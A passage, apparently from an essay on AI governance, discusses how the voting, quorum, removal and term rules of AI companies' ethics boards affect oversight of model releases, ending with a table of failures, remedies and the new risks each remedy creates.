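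The paper suggested that employees could make a company follow its ethics board by threatening to leave. Seven months later, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in opposition to its board, so this idea also looks weaker than it did.

No leading developer seems to have tried a matching override, in which the company's directors could overrule the ethics board only with at least as large a share of the vote as the board had reached. If the ethics board voted 4–3 to stop a release, overruling it would take six of nine company directors. After a 5–2 vote, it would take seven. This would reward overseers for persuading their colleagues, but it would also let management make a decision easier to overrule by winning over a single overseer.

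### Surviving is easier to measure than overseeing

Most of these remedies help a body keep its seats filled, reach a quorum and make decisions by vote. A committee can do all this and still oversee badly, for example by approving every model based on management's summary. The Federal Trade Commission could still act after its Democrats were dismissed, but it had no members left to dissent.

When oversight works well, the body hears about bad test results while there is still time to act, and the company sometimes changes its plans because of the body's decisions. Occasional split votes may also be a healthy sign, since people who consider hard cases independently won't always agree.

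Requiring approval for a release and protecting members from removal over their votes are the rules most likely to improve oversight, because they affect what members learn and how freely they can act on it. Staggered terms and extensions mostly keep current members in place. They are worth having if those members are good at the job, and a body needs some way to judge that before it makes them hard to replace.

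| Failure | Remedy | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| A tie lets a model out | A release needs a majority's approval | Opponents gain from delay and empty seats |
| Absences produce ties | An odd number of seats, with a substitute | Whoever picks the substitute can sway close votes |
| A tie blocks an urgent decision | A casting vote for an independent chair | The chair gains when an opponent's seat is empty |
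| A term ends with no successor | The member stays for up to a year | She depends on the goodwill of her appointers |
| Members reject every candidate | An outsider fills the seat after a deadline | The company captures the outsider, or one side waits for the deadline |
| Someone tries to replace the whole board at once | Staggered terms | Entrenchment of a careless or divided board |
| Members lose their seats over their votes | Removal only for cause and by a supermajority | A bad member with a few friends is safe |
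| A removal leaves an empty seat | Removal only by electing a successor | Someone whom most members distrust stays |
| A minority keeps reopening decisions | Limits on reconsideration | The body ignores new evidence |
| A majority rewrites the voting rule | A higher quota for changing the rules | Mistakes in the rules become hard to correct |
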